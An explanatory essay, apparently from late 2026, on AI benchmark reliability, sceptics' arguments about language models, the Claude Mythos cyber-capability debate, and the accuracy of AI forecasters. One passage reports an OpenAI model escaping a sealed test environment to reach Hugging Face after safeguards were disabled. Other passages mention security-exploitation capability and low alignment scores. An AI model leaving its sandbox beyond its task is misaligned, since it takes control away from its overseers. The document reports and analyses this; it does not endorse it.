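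| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

Every model is more consistent than it would be if its errors were independent, because its errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra is an extreme case. Given four tries at a question, it was right at least once 97.9% of the time, hardly more often than with one try, so it repeats nearly all of its remaining mistakes. This fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion that leading models rarely fail for lack of ability. They base that conclusion on a very lenient standard, which is that these models got at least one of 16 tries right in practically every family.

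About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The most common faults were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score by 42 points on mathematics and rule-following but by only 3 on vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found that models have trouble with images. It tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions that people can solve, and the best model got only 65.6% right within three tries.

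Kelly and colleagues' results do not show that people are more reliable than the best models. Individual people correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions that made it into the exam, which is below the single-try scores of the top five models. The researchers did not test people repeatedly or on the variants, so it is unknown how people would do on the strict measure. Among all the questions the researchers considered, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and logic, whereas the models were nearly perfect on mathematics and worst on vision. A manager who can roughly predict where a human assistant will make mistakes cannot do the same for an AI that can prove a theorem and then miscount mugs.

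The exam also exaggerates how often models fail at everyday requests, because the researchers picked questions that at least one model had already failed. But they used older models to pick them, and 16 of the 18 models they later tested came out after they had finished collecting questions.

### Why small error rates add up

Reliability matters most in long tasks. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the whole, then the chance of finishing is

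P = pⁿ

If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, an agent with an independent 98% chance of getting each step right would complete the task about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). To complete it 90% of the time, the agent would need to get about 99.8% of its steps right.

Real agents can do better, because they can notice a mistake and try again. Suppose the agent checks each step, catches 90% of its errors and gets one more attempt, which again succeeds 98% of the time. Each step now succeeds with probability

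0.98 + 0.02 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.9976

and the chance of completing 50 steps rises from 36% to 89%. A decent check does more here than a large improvement in the model would. Without checking, raising the success rate per step from 98% to 99% would bring the total to only 61%.

A check works only if it catches errors the model would otherwise miss. In programming, the agent can run the code, and a failed test exposes a mistake even if the model was sure the code was correct. If the agent misreads a chart, it may well make the same mistake when it looks again, as GPT-6.2 Astra's repeated mistakes suggest. This difference helps explain why agents became dependable in programming first. It also fits a finding that Kelly and colleagues cite from Rabanser and others (2026), that agents' consistency has improved more slowly than their accuracy.

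### Tests built from paid work

ARC Prize warns that the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra's result on the benchmark "great and impressive" but expected many problems with open-ended tasks. The reception of GPT-6.2 Astra in November partly supports him. Mowshowitz found that the model could solve extremely hard problems but was poor at working out what the user wanted, and he reported mostly negative feedback from others. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reported users' complaints alongside the perfect score. Dissatisfied users are more likely to post than satisfied ones, but Altman also conceded that OpenAI had more to do to make its models "nice to work with".

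Two groups of researchers have tried to build tests from work that people are paid to do. One of these tests, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own work, such as writing a legal brief or making a set of slides. Other professionals then compared a model's work with an expert's, without knowing which was which. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and graders rated its work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the comparisons.

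A month later, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, reported very different results. It tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. Graders judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects.

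Remote Labor Index projects take a human a median of about eleven and a half hours, while GDPval tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. The extra length explains only part of the gap. If a model succeeds at half of all seven-hour tasks, and longer projects just involve more of the same work, it should succeed at about a third of projects that last eleven and a half hours. The kind of work probably matters more. GDPval tasks provide the necessary background and usually require a document, which suits a language model. A freelance project may require a 3D model, an edited video and several files that are consistent with one another, and one bad file can make the whole delivery useless. Much of that work also has to look right, and models are weak at judging images.

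Both first results are more than a year old and come from models far weaker than today's. By December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts in about 71% of GDPval comparisons. According to Mowshowitz, the results it published for GPT-6.2 Astra come from a second version of the test that it keeps internal, so outsiders cannot repeat them. Today's agents would almost certainly pass more than 2.5% of the freelance projects, since METR's time horizons have grown about tenfold in a year. But those horizons come mostly from software tasks and can't be used to predict how an agent would do at animation.

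GDPx, a newer test of professional work from the research firm SemiAnalysis, includes a section on alignment, such as asking permission before acting and not leaking personal data. GPT-6.2 Astra took first place on the test in November. According to figures that Mowshowitz quotes, its alignment score was four times the previous best but still only 37.6%.

### Checking a company's claim: Claude Mythos

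In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but gave selected organisations access, and claimed the model was a leap forward in finding and exploiting security flaws. In Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, one sceptic complains that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that the announcement "smells overhyped". In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin gave 50/50 odds that its abilities had been overstated.

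The British government's AI Security Institute did get access to Mythos. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as more capable than earlier ones, with a significant improvement in simulated attacks that take many steps. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether Mythos could seriously damage a well-defended system.

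In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's two claims separately. To assess the claim about exploiting known flaws, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain, but Mythos is very likely a real advance on earlier models.

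Epoch also worked out why some people had seen no difference between the two models. Testers had run some benchmarks on an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than on the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners. Several other tests were nearly saturated, and the gap became clear only on newer, harder ones.

The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. No benchmark with room for higher scores measured the skill, so Epoch counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations had recorded. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos may not explain the whole rise, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The start-up AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic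 had publicised.

The curl project, which maintains a heavily audited data-transfer program, was a harder test because other AI tools had already searched its code. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was much more impressed and rated Mythos as highly as elite human researchers. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. That could still make a large practical difference, since someone has to check every report before fixing anything.

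## What have the sceptics argued, and which of their claims have held up?

The people who doubted Anthropic's claims about Mythos joined an argument that was already years old. Enough time has passed to check many of the sceptics' earlier claims. Their forecasts that progress was about to stall have mostly failed. Their warnings that the models make strange errors and that the industry promises too much have held up much better. Test scores cannot settle their best-known claim, that language models understand nothing.

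### Whether the models understand

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, gave the sceptics their most famous phrase. Much of the paper concerns the energy that training uses, the prejudices in text from the internet, and the risks of collecting more text than anyone can document. Its argument about understanding is short. A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. Language models learn from the forms alone, so they have no access to meaning. If their text seems coherent, that is because readers are used to text that somebody meant, and supply the meaning themselves. A model, on this account, stitches words together according to the odds that they combine, "without any reference to meaning". ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.)

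This argument applies as much to a model that proves theorems as to one that writes nonsense, so better performance can't refute it. Bender and colleagues anticipated this, writing that a model might handle forms well enough to "cheat its way through tests" of understanding. A model's mistakes don't prove the argument either, since people also make mistakes about things they understand. The dispute is over what understanding is and whether anything could acquire it from text alone.

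The premise fits today's models less well than it fitted GPT-3. Developers now also train models on images and reward them for solving problems, and many products let a model run a program and read the result. Bender could answer that pixels and program outputs are only more forms. Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that people who call these systems mere parrots confuse how a model first learns with what the finished product can do. Lin recommends describing what a system can reliably do, without treating fluent writing as a sign of beliefs or desires. Lin also notes that "stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for a broad critique and only later became a general theory of what the models are.

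Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna took the critique further in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They argue that "AI" is a marketing term for a jumble of technologies, and that companies use the hype to justify replacing workers with worse automated services. Like Green's argument about hype, much of this concerns power and money, so better models would not refute it. But the word "con" also implies that the products don't do what their sellers say, which people can check product by product.

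### Claims that later results contradicted

The 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues made one testable claim, that language models succeed only at tasks that can be done by manipulating linguistic form. It cited experiments in which researchers had exposed this reliance on form by removing accidental clues from test questions. If the claim is right, a model should fail when a problem's familiar wording is changed but its logic stays the same.

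For a while, models did fail in this way at planning, finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In Blocksworld, the standard example, the planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues found in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) that GPT-4 solved only about 34% of Blocksworld problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), from Valmeekam's group, reported that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6%, but that no such model solved even 5% of a disguised version with the same logic but different words. Telling GPT-4 how to translate the disguised problems back raised its score only to 10%.

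Newer models do far better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new planning tasks to solve without tools. Some were Blocksworld problems with hundreds of blocks. A disguised version of the tasks replaced every name with a random string. They have since tested newer models, and the table shows how many tasks each model solved.

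| Planner | Ordinary tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of task despite the disguise, so memory may have helped it there. But on the other four kinds, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total when they were disguised. A model that depended on familiar wording could not have produced these results, so the testable part of the parrot argument has failed, at least for planning. Conventional programs still cost far less to run and remain better at some kinds of task.

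Gary Marcus argued that progress in AI would stall in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022). Researchers at OpenAI had found that neural networks, the technology behind language models, predict words better as they get larger and train on more data. Marcus replied that this was an observed pattern that might not last, and that predicting words is a poor measure of comprehension. He cited research in which making models larger had begun to bring smaller improvements in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and wrote that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules as ordinary software does. One of his main pieces of evidence was a 2021 contest at NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time it is played, in which a purely symbolic program beat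 the best neural networks by three to one.

The forecast about reasoning was wrong. The conventional planners that Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly beat are symbolic programs, like the winner at NetHack. Marcus had a stronger case when he doubted that size and data alone would be enough. Much of the later progress in reasoning came from reinforcement learning, and agents gain a lot from writing and running code, which is a form of symbol manipulation. But he had presented these limits as signs of a wall, and developers got round many of them within three years.

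Marcus's clearest miss came later. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted the kind of progress that AI has since made in mathematics. Todd recounts that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". The apparent solution of the Navier–Stokes problem came fourteen months later. Few experts had expected such a result, but most had not ruled it out so firmly in public.

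Many more people predicted a stall in August 2025, when GPT-5 disappointed them. The strongest version of their argument was that bigger training runs seemed to have stopped producing much improvement, so companies had turned to refining the models they had, which would bring only modest gains. Newport's essay on GPT-5 is one example. The claim about bigger training runs had some merit, since OpenAI apparently had trouble scaling up the first stage of its training.

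The conclusion proved wrong almost immediately. By the end of 2025, the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, was 53%. Todd had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, and most forecasters expected much less than he did. METR's time horizons also kept growing quickly.

### Apple's puzzles

Two months before GPT-5 came out, researchers at Apple published a study that many people took as proof that reasoning models do not really reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose puzzles because they could make them harder without changing the rules, and could check every move by computer. They used four:

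- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: ferry n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
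- Blocks World: the block-stacking problem that planning researchers use.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple compared versions of the same models with and without reasoning, running each 25 times on every puzzle size. The ordinary versions did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, and the reasoning versions did better on moderately hard ones. Both scored zero on the hardest. As puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed completely, those models wrote less reasoning, although they were well under their length limit. Giving them the solution method for Tower of Hanoi did not help. The researchers acknowledged that puzzles test only a narrow part of reasoning, but suggested that current methods might be meeting "fundamental barriers".

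The most damaging reply was Lawsen's (2025) point, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. The Apple team had therefore marked models as failing at unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen also asked several models for a program to solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and in a small number of trials they nearly always wrote a correct one. This shows that the models knew the method. The Apple team had found that they could not carry it out by hand, which is a different ability.

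Lawsen thought that long answers might explain those failures, but eight disks need only 255 moves. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens (pieces of words) per move, that is about 2,550 tokens, and the models could use up to 64,000. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time. The model still failed at around eight disks. Given only solvable versions of River Crossing, however, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. So the critics were right about River Crossing, but the Apple team had found a real weakness in the models' performance on Tower of Hanoi.

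Could small slips alone explain that weakness? Suppose a model solves the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, 95% of the time. If its error rate per move stayed the same, it would solve eight disks with probability

0.95^(255/31) ≈ 0.66

and ten disks about 18% of the time. The fall is steep even though the model is no worse at any single move. A steep fall is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped reasoning. But the models in Apple's study did much worse than this at eight disks, so they must also have made more errors per move as the puzzle grew. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before the fiftieth with twelve.

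Newer models handle harder puzzles before they break down. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models on nine puzzles at rising levels of difficulty. In a puzzle about satisfying logical conditions, most models began to fail at the third level, while GPT-5 Pro solved everything up to the sixth. In a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, only Gemini 3 Pro passed the fourth level, and no model passed the fifth.

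A system built from several copies of a model can go much further. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using fairly small models without reasoning. Their system asks for one move at a time and repeats the question until one answer leads every other by k votes. If a model gives the right move with probability p, and all its wrong answers agree (the worst case), the right move wins with probability

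1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If the model had a 99% chance of getting each step right and an answer needed a lead of three votes to be accepted, the system would finish the whole puzzle without an error about 34% of the time. With a required lead of four, it would do so about 99% of the time. But people had to divide the task into steps, and voting helps only if the model is usually right. Still, the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues found does not fundamentally limit what people can build from these models.

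### Claims that still have support

Marcus's complaint about errors has held up better than his forecasts. In the 2022 essay, he described giving GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. Errors are rarer now, but models still fail at things that people find easy. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that they respond to how a problem looks rather than to what it requires. The researchers left extended reasoning off, so the models might do better at their strongest settings. But the results of Humanity's First Exam suggest the same conclusion.

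Models can also solve very hard versions of a task and still be unreliable at it. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest possible plan for some Blocksworld problems with more than 100 target blocks, but produced a valid plan only about 58% of the time in that series of tests. Marcus argued in 2022 that deep learning suits work where rough results are good enough and occasional errors do little harm. That is still sensible advice for anyone who lacks a good way to check a model's output.

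The complaint about inflated promises has support too. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would do better within five years. Marcus wrote in his essay that, by 2022, it had not replaced a single radiologist. Executives have also missed their own targets.

The science writer Philip Ball argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. Todd's comparison of forecasts is evidence against this when it comes to how fast the models improve. Company leaders were a little too optimistic over the past eighteen months, and what they expected within six months typically took between six and eighteen. Superforecasters, who have proven records of predicting world events,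 underestimated progress by much more than the leaders overestimated it.

Ball also gives an example from medicine. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so, which Ball says leaves people who develop drugs aghast. Someone who builds models may know a lot about the next model but little about clinical trials. Ball's rule is therefore reasonable for forecasts about medicine or the economy, but a poor guide to forecasts about the models themselves.

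### Is talk of danger marketing?

Ball writes mainly about warnings that AI could kill everyone. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic out of concern about its direction, set off the latest round in 2026. Evan Hubinger, an engineer at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10% or more.

Some critics dismiss such warnings as advertising. Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but argues that alarm can sell the technology whatever the speaker intends, since anything able to wipe out civilisation must be powerful. Alarm may also distract from present harms such as fraud and deepfakes.

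The usual reply is that people with no product to sell give the same warnings, most prominently Hinton, who has left Google. His example is good evidence that the warnings are more than marketing, but it doesn't make them correct. Hinton was wrong about radiologists, and Ball says cognitive scientists despair of his claims about AI and consciousness. A reputation for danger can also cost a company sales, as may have happened to Anthropic when the US government took Claude Fable 5 off the market.

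A commercial motive doesn't make a warning false. Anthropic obviously had an interest in making Mythos sound formidable, but outsiders who examined the evidence found a real advance in its ability to attack computer systems. Nobody can measure the chance of human extinction in the way that outsiders could measure this ability, and Ball is right that journalists should have asked Hubinger where the 10% came from.

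Ball also objects to how people describe real incidents. An OpenAI model meant to stay inside a sealed test environment found a way into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing data, and many reports described it as having "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. OpenAI was therefore responsible, but that should not reassure anyone who worries that companies will make similar mistakes with stronger models.

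### Did the sceptics move their standards?

Enthusiasts often accuse sceptics of changing the test whenever a model passes it, and Marcus provides a documented case. In a 2022 essay he wrote that the returns from making models bigger might already be diminishing in some areas, including reasoning. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he said the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. The essay did argue something close to that, which nobody can yet refute, but his later description leaves out the claim about diminishing returns, which later models contradicted.

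Marcus has also never given a date for the wall he predicts. He had already written in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", much as he had anticipated in 2012. A warning that stays the same for ten years is no help in predicting whether next year's models will be better. His consistency is a virtue on other matters. He wrote in *Two years later* that he would "absolutely raise the same concerns", and his doubts in 2026 about how models handle open-ended work resemble those he had about GPT-3.

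Defenders of the models have also changed their arguments. In the first version of his reply to Apple, Lawsen calculated that a model would run out of room at about seven disks, close to where the collapse occurred. Commenters objected that the calculation assumed a model writes out the full list of moves at every step, which models do not do. The corrected limit was 12 or 13 disks, well above the number at which the collapse occurred. Lawsen then proposed that models choose to stop early, and wrote that his overall conclusion was unchanged.

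Valmeekam's group, by contrast, kept the same standard. The researchers included disguised Blocksworld problems in their 2023 study and used them again on stronger models in 2024. In the title of the second paper, they asked whether OpenAI's new reasoning models could do what earlier models could not. Corrêa and colleagues could therefore test the claim that language models cannot plan by the sceptics' own standard. They used the same kind of disguise on problems with up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in the group's standard test.

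## Whose forecasts of AI progress came closest?

A forecast of AI progress can be tested if it gives a date and a number, such as "the best model will score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025". Nearly every group that has made such forecasts since 2022 has underestimated progress. AI experts mostly came closer than superforecasters, and people who expected very fast progress came closest. Several heads of AI companies made the opposite mistake and promised too much too early.

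Counting hits is a poor way to compare forecasters, because anyone can improve a hit rate by choosing easy predictions. The annual State of AI Report, written by investors, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its own 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. Whether that is a good record depends on how hard the predictions were. Forecasts can be compared when several people put a probability on the same event, because they all face the same difficulty.

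### A tournament held just before ChatGPT

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Some were superforecasters and the rest were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They made their forecasts over four stages of deliberation (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument because it wanted to know whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds.

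By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, which the institute reviewed in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the 38 questions concerned AI benchmarks or contests. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
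| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' shows how strongly each result favours the experts. The four ratios are about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7, and if the results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1. But all four results depended on how fast language models would improve, so a person who misjudged that would probably have missed all of them. If the results tested only that one judgement, the evidence for the experts is closer to 3 to 1.

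The experts may also have been lucky that AI advanced quickly. On climate technology, experts were too optimistic, more so than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Perhaps experts in any technology tend to expect fast progress, which helped them on AI and hurt them on hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the two groups did about equally well, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

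The Forecasting Research Institute also found no link between how well people did on these short-term questions and how likely they thought human extinction was. Accurate forecasts about benchmarks are therefore little reason to trust someone's opinion on whether AI will cause extinction.

### What enthusiasts expected of 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the actual results with the median forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest around the end of 2024. The respondents seemed especially likely to overestimate AI, since most had some experience in the field, though usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030.

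| Measure | When they forecast | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at the current rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
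| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were too low on three of the five benchmarks, though only slightly on RE-Bench. They were almost exact on FrontierMath and too high on SWE-Bench Verified. The FrontierMath forecast looks better than it was because people who answered after OpenAI announced a score of 24% for o3 in December 2024 raised the median. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3's score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement.

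The forecasters understood the models fairly well but were much worse at predicting how customers and the public would respond. They expected only about half the revenue that the AI companies reached. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an OpenAI figure from August 2024. But Epoch AI calculates that the three companies' revenue was really about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. Even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold. The same forecasters expected public concern about technology to reach about three times its actual level.

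### A panel that answers again and again

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people questions about AI every month. Its experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, and superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that repeated questions, unlike a single survey, can show whether somebody's view changes with the evidence.

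In the first results of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Nearly all the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting. The median doesn't show how much the experts' expectations varied, which was a great deal.

The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Two of its questions used METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate. Another was how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

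| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expected impact by 2040, asked in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Expected impact by 2040, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Change | +0.20 | +0.39 | +0.07 |

Before the round closed, METR had credited Claude Mythos Preview with just over 3 hours, nearly matching the forecasts for the end of 2026. The eight-hour forecasts may also be passed soon. In November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at METR's usual 50% success rate. If their 80% horizon is shorter than their 50% horizon by the same factor as GPT-5's was, it is already about seven hours.

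Taken together, the public's median answers imply strangely slow progress. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings (log₂(8/3)), and the medians spread these over roughly ten years, or one doubling every seven years, whereas METR had measured one every few months. These are medians of separate answers, so perhaps no individual expects exactly this. People had been told that the current record was 1.5 hours, which probably helped them with the first question, but on the second they seem to have assumed that progress would almost stop.

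On the impact scale, the superforecasters expected less than the experts in 2025 but then raised their forecasts about twice as much. The public's forecasts started lowest and hardly changed, so the gap between the public and the superforecasters doubled in nine months, from 0.32 to 0.64 points. Most individual experts and superforecasters changed their forecasts little. Among the 264 who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by as much.

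The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can outdo a professional in the top tenth at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. But it asked the experts to assume that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. The forecast therefore implies about a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050.

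### A question that measured something else

The institute misreported a question from LEAP's first round that described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

Panellists had estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, not how likely each scenario was. Suppose one panellist feels sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid and that everyone will agree. Both might answer 23%, though the first gives rapid progress no chance. A critic made this objection in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, comparing the mistake to confusing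 a candidate's share of the vote with the chance of winning. In December 2025 the institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Both now give 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid".

The critic also complained that even the slow scenario was extremely ambitious, because in it AI handles about half of all freelance software jobs that would take a person eight hours. The question offered no option for near-stagnation, which may have pushed people towards higher answers. One of the report's authors replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. The critic's point about the wording of the options is fair, but a year later the scenario no longer looks ambitious, at least for software and mathematics. In it, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds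 of open problems. The scenario also included household robots that can load a dishwasher, and success at mathematics is weak evidence of progress on those.

### What AI researchers expected

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. An OpenAI model seems to have done so 21 months after the survey, and another of the prize problems was solved two months later.

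Researchers had given a similar answer a year earlier, in the 2023 survey. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, they expected such a solution to take 27 years, which points to about 2050. So a year of rapid progress did not bring the expected date any closer, although different people answered each time.

The AI researcher Christian Szegedy did better. He argued in 2020 that computers should overtake people at proving theorems by 2030, because they had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician's account of AI in the field, colleagues took this for a joke because it rested on two data points. The forecast now looks conservative, but they were right that the argument was weak, and one success is not enough to judge a forecaster by.

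These surveys' results also depend on wording. The critic of LEAP noted that in an AI Impacts survey, the median date changed by 69 years when the question asked when machines would do all human "occupations" instead of all "tasks". The headline date for human-level AI also moved, from 2061 in the first survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether researchers were learning from events or following an old habit of predicting such AI 15 to 25 years ahead.

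Researchers have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in Asterisk, compared the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 milestones with what AI could do by 2023 and judged them "just right" overall. That comparison predates reasoning models. Forecasts based on the pace of the 2010s may have been sensible at the time and then failed when progress sped up in 2024.

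### Todd's comparison, and his own mistakes

Todd's October 2026 review covers the most groups. He judges superforecasters and the public to have been the most pessimistic, AI researchers somewhat more accurate, and company leaders slightly too optimistic. He has been a member of the LEAP panel since August 2025, so he could also score his own forecasts.

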